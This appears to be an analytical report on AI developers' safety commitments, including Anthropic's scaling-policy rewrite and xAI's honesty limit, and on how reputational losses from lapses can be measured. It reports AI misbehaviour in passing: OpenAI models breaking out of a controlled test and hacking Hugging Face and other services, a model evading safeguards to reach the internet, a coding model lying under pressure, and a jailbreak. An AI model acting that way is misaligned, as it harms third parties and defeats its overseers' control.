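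In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must wait until it matches them. Anthropic made no promise to delay in the race that most worries people, in which at least one close rival is careless.

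Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped in 2023, and a single company might not be able to achieve the strictest security without government help.

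Anthropic had never fully defined its higher safety levels, so it could have defined them in a way that was easy to meet. It said it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. This disclosure is good evidence of candour, because a company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to set easy standards quietly.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". But he said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

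Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change to *TIME*. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a blog summary of the interview, he denied that it was a U-turn and argued that if Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, it would lose both its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research. This reasoning assumes that Anthropic's presence makes the other developers safer, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had rivals. The company says it has since become less hopeful that governments will step in before the hardest thresholds arrive.

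### The critics' case

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the promise to pause as the company's core commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He also noted that Karnofsky, who now considers the old strategy of making specific commitments a mistake, was not at the company when it made them.

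Karnofsky is right about the text, but people also relied on what Anthropic's staff told them. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said he should hold the company to it. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent. Another reader disputed that exception because Karnofsky had once written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Klein and Leffler define a contract by the outcome people anticipate, so if employees did encourage this expectation, an escape clause in the document doesn't settle the complaint. However, the evidence that they encouraged it is one person's memory of private conversations.

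Others had never expected Anthropic to keep the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he would feel betrayed if he'd ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He resembles the customer who assumes the shop is exaggerating and pays only 50. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a reader rightly asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance, since anyone can claim afterwards to have seen through a promise.

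In 2024, Hermle and Leicht predicted that developers would discard policies of this kind once they became inconvenient. The pause commitment fits their prediction. The safeguards against chemical and biological weapons fit it less well, because Anthropic switched them on in May 2025 and promised in version 3.0 to maintain or improve them. But the company says it could do this at reasonable cost, so these safeguards may never have been inconvenient enough to test the prediction. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It said the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk.

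Both defenders and critics of version 3.0 can point to its timing. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. A defender can say the company gave notice of the change before the old rules required it to act, while a critic can say it dropped those rules just as they were becoming more likely to apply.

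### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic now publishes, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. It promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

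Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. One goal was to build an internal method of bypassing its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A dated goal is easier to check than a promise to pause at an uncertain threshold, but Anthropic does the grading itself and explicitly does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

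The old thresholds were meant to set off an alarm at a definite moment. Reports and goals don't stop anything by themselves, and gu-log passes on a warning about "frog-boiling", in which danger builds up gradually without any such moment.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. In April it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also made clear that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Every company is already free to pause, so this only expresses an attitude. In July it replaced its promise to show the complete Risk Reports to all regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of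 the information. But it had been counting on those readers to object if the public version left out too much, and fewer people can now do so.

The policy may also meet some of Anthropic's legal requirements, and the company uses separate compliance documents for those that go further or differ.

### A threshold that is hard to read

The wording of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much more demanding. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year of doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase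 (9 × 9).

In version 3.4, Anthropic settled another ambiguity. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but overall progress would not have sped up. This choice is reasonable because the company wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration, but the company was setting the terms of its own limit while its models were approaching it.

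By November 2026, the public had several answers to whether Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, judging with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording allows for this because it counts progress Anthropic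 expects as well as progress it has observed.

According to *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, the company had warned investors a week earlier that it might change the policy again, and admitted that it had once noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic must get outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports on models that cross it, and crossing it can also trigger the two conditional duties to delay. Yet on 30 November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its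 safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

These delays show that a leading developer can slow down by itself for a few weeks, although the old policy might have required a much longer stop. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's movement in a stock less than two weeks old, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough in defeating encryption, is weak evidence of how investors value caution.

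In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot check whether that condition has been met, because it depends on what the company believes.

Customers had not obviously punished Anthropic for the rewrite, since Claude gained users in the same month. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Those complaints are about the pace of Anthropic's research, so they can't be counted as a penalty for changing the policy. The Center for AI Safety released a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company's stock market debut in November, but Anthropic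 still raised more than $81 billion. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, according to the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a promise with a number in it. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and published the full framework in August.

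xAI's framework included a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else, such as instructions to protect a company's image. The model counts as lying if it contradicts its own belief. Under this lenient but unusually clear limit, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time.

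Within days xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK. xAI's defence was that the model was meant for programming and that people were unlikely to use it as a general assistant. This has some merit, because few programmers will ask a coding tool to mislead the public about a company. But programmers depend on the tool to tell them truthfully whether its code works. MASK doesn't measure that directly, though a high dishonesty rate is hardly reassuring.

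xAI had made a rule about deploying models, and it deployed this one. If it wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one into a framework it had only just finished. Its defence amounts to a revision made after the result was known. Still, xAI disclosed the score, and without that disclosure few people would have known there was anything to explain.

### Who decides what a promise meant

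In the Klein–Leffler model, buyers who learn that a firm has cheated all leave together, which they can do because they agree on what counts as cheating. In the xAI case, anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, but a customer who accepted the company's explanation had no reason to leave. OpenAI and its critics similarly disagree about whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

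The effect on the bond can be large. Suppose the firm that charges 83 cheats and every customer learns what it did, but only one in five considers it a breach and leaves. The firm saves 30 on each unit by cheating and loses premiums worth only 6. To keep it honest, the premium would have to rise from 3 to 15, and the price from 83 to 95. A developer can therefore gain by breaking a promise if enough customers think its meaning is open to debate, even if they aren't persuaded by the developer's interpretation.

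A court would settle a dispute over what an ordinary contract means, but under Anthropic's policy a member of the company's own staff makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The company also commissions a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

METR comes closest to an independent judge, but its reviews show that it is still far from being one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October 2026 assessment, although it redacted nothing. METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could disclose that redactions had been made. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed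 most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it. A reviewer in that position can publish an opinion but cannot make the company or its customers accept it.

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

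## How to measure a reputational loss at a company without listed shares

Investors can punish a company for breaking a safety promise without agreeing on what the promise meant. Anyone who thinks the lapse will cost the company money can sell, and the share price combines their opinions into one number. Economists have used share prices to estimate the reputational losses of polluters and banks. But OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until November 2026, so many of the best-known lapses happened at companies without a share price.

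### The event study

To run an event study, a researcher starts with a period before the news, often 100 to 250 trading days, and estimates how the share usually moves with the market. Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1 percent, and alpha (α) is its average daily drift apart from the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return predicted from the market:

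abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion admits that it skipped safety tests, and its shares fall 6 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent. If β is 1.2 and α is close to zero, the shares would have fallen 2.4 percent because of the market alone. The abnormal return is −3.6 percent, a loss of $3.6 billion. If investors expect fines and lawsuits to cost $0.8 billion and repairs to cost $0.3 billion, the remaining $2.5 billion is the reputational loss.

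The subtraction is hard. Investors don't publish their forecasts of fines, so researchers often use the penalties that courts and regulators eventually imposed, which may differ greatly from what investors expected at the time. The figure for reputation also ends up including any legal costs the researcher misses and any income lost for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, a developer that has to run a month of skipped tests will release its next model later and lose sales, even if every customer still trusts it.

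Shares also move for no identifiable reason. If this developer's shares typically stray 2 percent a day from the prediction, an abnormal fall would have to be about 4 percent to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the fall of 3.6 percent wouldn't be. Researchers average many cases so that random movements largely cancel out. Armour and colleagues studied 26 British companies that harmed customers or investors, so the random error in their average is about a fifth of that in a single case. There are too few lapses at listed AI developers for averaging to help much.

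The method also needs a date on which the news surprised investors. OpenAI's compute pledge has no such date because the news came out gradually. Even if OpenAI had been listed, any loss would have been spread over several dates, and other news came out on each of them.

### Alphabet and the missing model card

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed, but any effect of the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its share price is hard to separate from the effect of new tariffs. Google gave reporters its explanations for the missing card on 2 and 3 April 2025. President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world after the stock market closed on 2 April. The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.8 percent and Alphabet fell about 4 percent.

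Alphabet's abnormal return that day was −0.2 percent if its β was 0.8, +0.8 percent if it was 1, and +1.8 percent if it was 1.2. A positive figure is therefore not good evidence that investors liked the missing card. When the whole market moves this much, a small error in β can change the estimate by more than the news does. The index fell another 6 percent on 4 April and rose 9.5 percent on 9 April. Google published the card on 16 April, and a day later a federal judge ruled that the company had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business.

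Alphabet's size would make a reputational loss hard to detect even in a calm month. The company was worth about $1.9 trillion, so if its shares typically stray 1.5 percent a day from the prediction, an abnormal fall would have to exceed $50 billion to stand out. A lapse could cost Google several billion dollars in future profit without showing up in an event study.

### Substitutes for a share price

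A private company gets a new price when it raises money. Investors actually pay this price, but it changes only a few times a year, and the company chooses when. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause commitment. By late May the valuation was $965 billion, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*.

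The rise in Anthropic's valuation makes a collapse of investor confidence implausible, but it can't rule out a loss of tens of billions of dollars. If the policy rewrite had cost Anthropic 5 percent of its value, the company would otherwise have been worth about $1,016 billion in May, and we can't tell from the funding round whether it lost that $51 billion. The February investors may also have agreed on their price before the new policy came out.

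A headline valuation can also hide a loss. New investors in private companies usually get preferred shares, which pay them back before other shareholders if the company fails or sells for a low price. A company that investors trust less could keep the same valuation by offering them better protection, and outsiders rarely see those terms.

Between funding rounds, some companies let employees sell shares to selected investors. These sales could be very informative because employees are the most likely to know about a skipped test. If they offered twice as much of their stock as in the previous sale, that might be a warning. But the company usually sets the price and limits how much each person can sell, and many employees sell for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house.

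Brokers also quote prices for private shares. Many of these are asking prices at which nobody has traded, and the company can often block a sale. A quote that doesn't change for a month after a lapse may only mean that no shares were sold.

Crypto exchanges offer a faster substitute, contracts that follow traders' guesses about a company's future share price without giving them any shares. These trade day and night, but until the company lists, there is no share price to correct a bad guess. Coinbase, one of the exchanges, warned customers that Anthropic's listing price could be 25 percent above or below the contract's price, crypto.news reported. A constant gap would not affect an event study, which uses only changes in price. But if the gap changes with traders' moods, those changes will look like news about the company.

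Another option is to measure the change in a listed partner's share price. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI. If a lapse cut 5 percent from OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, Microsoft's part of the loss would be about $11 billion. That is less than 0.4 percent of a company worth $3 trillion, which is too small to detect. Microsoft's shares could also rise, because staff and customers who leave OpenAI may move to Microsoft. When OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023, Microsoft's shares fell almost 2 percent. They rose about 2 percent on the Monday, after Microsoft had offered him a job.

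Usage data can show a reputational loss without relying on investors. If a developer's paying customers grew by 3 percent after a lapse while its rivals' grew by 8 percent, the lapse may have reduced its growth by 5 percentage points. This comparison is the most direct test of whether customers punish a lapse, but it can't measure the value of future profits.

Usage has its own confounders, above all the quality of competing models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered disappointing by the company's standards. He attributed this to an impressive new model from OpenAI, unpopular models from Anthropic, and concerns about data retention, and also mentioned claims that business is slower in the summer. Attributing the slowdown to the pause commitment would require ruling out all of these, along with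 the two weeks in June when Anthropic couldn't sell its best models.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security and a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* noted that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

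The next day, a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid that tracks Anthropic's expected share price fell 3.7 percent to about $1,627. The figures come from CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026), which other sites repeated. Despite the headline, the contracts are not shares. A 3.7 percent fall in Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would be a loss of about $36 billion. But the open interest, meaning the value of all outstanding contracts, was only about $8.6 million, so a fall of that size moves about $320,000 from traders who bet on a rise to traders who bet on a fall.

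The significance of the fall depends on how much the contract's price moves on an ordinary day. CoinDesk did not report the contract's volatility, so the table shows results for several possible values, assuming that daily movements follow a normal distribution.

| Daily volatility | Ordinary days with a move of at least 3.7%, up or down | Move needed to stand out from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 2.0% |
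| 2% | 6% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 22% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 46% | 9.8% |

If daily volatility were 5 percent, the contract would move this much almost every other day, and the fall would be indistinguishable from noise. The fall would stand out only if volatility were below about 1.9 percent, which would be remarkably low for such a small market.

CoinDesk's own prices suggest that the contract was more volatile than that. A 3.7 percent fall to $1,627 must have started near $1,690. The contract had traded above $1,800 in the days after Fable 5's launch, so it had already lost at least 6 percent. A fall of that size over three days would be typical if daily volatility were about 3.5 percent, and at that volatility the price would move by at least 3.7 percent on about three days in ten. This is a rough estimate from very few prices, and some of the earlier fall could have been a reaction to the order on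 Friday evening, before the period that CoinDesk measured.

The formula also lacks a market return, because stock exchanges are closed on Saturdays. A similar contract on OpenAI would be a better comparison anyway. If both contracts had fallen, traders were probably worried about government intervention in AI generally, which would have been reasonable. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

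Even if the whole 3.7 percent was a reaction to the order, it would be no larger than the reaction to a mediocre quarter. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic lost about 4 percent of its value on the third-quarter revenue news.

Lost sales would account for very little of a fall in Anthropic's valuation. Mowshowitz's figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $1.8 billion every two weeks. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the restrictions after a little over two weeks. The company's other models kept bringing in revenue throughout, but even losing all its sales for that time would have cost Anthropic only about 0.2 percent of its valuation. The rest of the fall would mostly reflect fear of a longer ban, of further orders, or of trouble with the stock market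 listing, for which Anthropic (2026) had submitted confidential draft papers on 1 June. A researcher would have to subtract all of these effects to find any loss of trust.

Most importantly, the order was a government action over a reported security weakness, not a lapse by the developer. A developer that had kept every promise could face the same order, so the episode can't show how investors treat one that breaks its word. With a more reliable price, it might show what it costs a developer to lose permission to sell its best product. Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* (2026) uses the episode in much the same way, as a guide for investors to the risk of regulatory intervention.

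### What the Hugging Face incident cost

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then spent 3 million hours of chip time on the investigation, using AI models to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts valued the chip time at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, considered $7 million most likely. At $7 million, the chip time was worth less than 0.001% of OpenAI's March valuation. It may not have been extra spending, since OpenAI could have taken the chips from its research budget.

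The delay to OpenAI's research probably cost more. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had paused parts of its training for that long, and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, so leaving every chip idle for two weeks would have wasted about $1.9 billion. The actual waste must have been far smaller, because smaller training runs and work on products continued. These figures exclude whatever OpenAI lost by having its next models later, which nobody outside the company can estimate.

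The hack was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the hack, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, so some of the cost of the pause came from keeping that commitment. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards, including the closer monitoring, were not a direct reaction to the hack.

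After the hack, OpenAI had to find out what its models had done and secure its systems, whether or not anyone trusted it. Altman also had to answer reporters' questions on Capitol Hill, where he admitted that there could be more victims. OpenAI had no comparable expenses when it withheld compute from the Superalignment team or released GPT-4.1 without a system card, because there was no intruder to trace and no systems to repair. Withholding the compute saved it chips, and skipping the card saved it work.

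An event study would subtract what OpenAI spent on the investigation and repairs, because a company with no reputation to lose would have had to pay for them too. The reputational loss would come from what customers and investors did afterwards. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its initial share price, which is plausible but cannot be checked until the shares are listed. Even then, the effect will be hard to isolate. Many people praised OpenAI for its openness, and Anthropic found three cases of its own models doing the same thing, so customers worried about rogue agents had less reason to switch.

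### What Anthropic's listing makes measurable

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Researchers will be able to compare its daily share price before and after its next lapse, but an event study also needs a baseline. If a researcher wants 120 trading days, the baseline won't be complete until about the middle of May 2027. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning after Anthropic announced its training delay, but there were only six earlier trading days to compare that with. For now, a researcher could use the β of similar companies, but the estimate would have a wide margin of error.

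The prospectus also matters for the baseline, because Anthropic uses it to tell investors what to expect. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares their 69,800 words with the 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that its models could improve faster than it can develop and apply matching safety measures. It also conceded that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

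Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the warnings is a poor measure of the danger. But they still affect the results of an event study, which detects only surprises. Investors who have read that safety measures may fall behind have presumably priced this in, and a later lapse will move the share price only if it is worse than they expected. A small reaction could therefore mean that investors don't care about safety promises, or that they never expected Anthropic to keep all of them.

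Some of the most specific warnings about reputation in Anthropic's prospectus concern a limit that the company kept. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned its views on safety could provoke a "political backlash".

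The shares could therefore fall because Anthropic kept a commitment or rise because it dropped one. A study that pooled all news about AI safety might find no average effect even if investors reacted strongly to each event.

Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained instead that the company wrote very little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus has that focus because it exists to inform people who might buy the shares. The share price will have the same limitation, since harm to outsiders will lower it only if investors expect the company to bear some of the cost.

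Investors unhappy with Anthropic can sell their shares, but they have little power to replace its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. This arrangement could protect managers who make an expensive decision for safety, but it would protect them equally well after a safety lapse. A fall in the share price would still hurt them by reducing their own wealth and making it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares.

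OpenAI remains private. In June 2026 it confirmed that it had confidentially filed for a listing (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By December it was planning to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Until it lists, evidence on the reputational loss from its lapses has to come mainly from its funding rounds and customers.

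## OpenAI's valuation, users and business sales after the 2024 safety departures

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. By the end of November 2026, its annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion to about $50 billion. The company survived the departures, but the growth doesn't rule out that they harmed it.

### Who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated four months after leaving that the company's staff for the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is an informed estimate, not a company record. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named ten of those who left: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

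Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, and Schulman followed in August. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. A researcher who leaves for a competitor deprives OpenAI of their skills and also strengthens the competitor.

Burns, Kirchner, Wu, Leike and Sutskever co-wrote the Superalignment team's best-known paper, published in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Their work also had commercial value. Goldman pointed out that researchers who worry about future AI invented some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. OpenAI kept part of this expertise by moving some of the remaining researchers to teams where they could do similar work. It also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who specialises in AI security, to its board.

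Kokotajlo described the exits as people "individually giving up" but could not speak for everyone's reasons. His own doubts about OpenAI's culture began before the boardroom fight of November 2023. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. When Schulman resigned, however, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. Some of those who left may therefore have had no grievance over safety or the compute pledge.

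Any estimate of the exits as a penalty must exclude the people who would have left anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 percent of these researchers would have left in an ordinary year and that each replacement cost $10 million. OpenAI would have lost four or five of the 30 anyway, leaving nine or ten departures to explain. Replacing ten people would cost $100 million, or less than 0.1 percent of investors' valuation of OpenAI that October. Real estimates would require turnover figures for OpenAI's other researchers and for safety researchers at rival companies, along with the pay OpenAI had to offer new recruits.

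Even accurate hiring data from 2024 could misstate what the departures cost OpenAI. If OpenAI didn't want to replace the researchers, losing them saved it money. The data also won't include the cost of an expensive accident three years later that the researchers would have prevented.

### The company's growth

The table puts OpenAI's business figures next to its main lapses and other safety events.

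| Date | Valuation | Weekly ChatGPT users | Annualised revenue | Business customers | Safety events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | | 100 million | $2bn | | |
| February 2024 | $80bn | | | | |
| May 2024 | | | | | Sutskever and Leike resign; OpenAI disbands their team |
| August–September 2024 | | 200 million | | 1 million seats | Kokotajlo reports that nearly half the staff working on human-level AI safety have left |
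| October 2024 | $157bn | | | | |
| December 2024 | | 300 million | $6bn | | |
| February 2025 | | 400 million | | | Deep Research released without a system card |
| March–April 2025 | $300bn | | | | GPT-4.1 released without a card; safety framework narrowed |
| October 2025 | $500bn | 800 million | | | |
| December 2025 | | Over 800 million | Over $20bn | Over 1 million businesses | |
| March 2026 | $852bn | | | | GPT-5.4 Pro released without its own card |
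| July 2026 | | | | | OpenAI models hack into Hugging Face |
| September–October 2026 | | 1.2 billion | $50bn | | |
| November 2026 | $1.25tn (round unfinished) | | $50bn | | |

OpenAI's finance chief published the revenue figures for 2023 to 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). The user count for December 2025 comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), and the latest one comes from an interview with Friar summarised in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI or its executives announced the earlier user counts. The company also announced the valuations of October 2024 and March 2025, while The New York Times and Bloomberg reported those from employee share sales in February 2024 and October 2025. The newest valuation comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

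The business column mixes two units. OpenAI counted seats (individual employees with a paid account) in 2024 and businesses in late 2025. A company with 500 seats counts as one business, so these two numbers can't show a growth rate.

Annualised revenue is also a loose measure. It projects sales from a recent period, which may be a quarter, a month or even one day, over a full year. OpenAI would not explain its method to Forlini for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $40 billion over a year, yet it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of that quarter. Fast growth late in the quarter or a generous method could explain the gap.

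OpenAI's business did not visibly decline after any of the lapses. Its valuation almost doubled between February and October 2024, although the resignations had been widely reported by the time investors joined the October round. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, the quarter that began with the Hugging Face hack. The hack hurt another company and made news for weeks, so it tested customers' loyalty more than a late system card did.

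### A smaller share of business spending

However, OpenAI lost market share to competitors. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on access to AI models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in late 2025. Menlo has surveyed American companies about this spending every year.

| Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
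|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 24% | – |
| July 2025 (by usage) | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| November 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024) noted, so it benefits from figures that make Anthropic look successful. Its estimates also involve a lot of judgement. In November 2025 Menlo asked 495 decision-makers how much of their AI work each model did, weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations, and checked the results against public financial reports.

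OpenAI's sales to these customers nearly tripled while its share fell from 34 percent to 27 percent. Menlo put total spending on model access at $3.5 billion in late 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025, so OpenAI's part would have been about $1.2 billion and then about $3.4 billion.

Most of the fall in OpenAI's share came in 2024, the year of the resignations, as one would expect if customers had punished the company. Menlo's survey that year also asked why businesses moved to a new model. At face value, safety was the most common reason, with 46 percent of businesses mentioning "security and safety considerations", compared with 44 percent for price, 42 percent for performance and 41 percent for new capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024).

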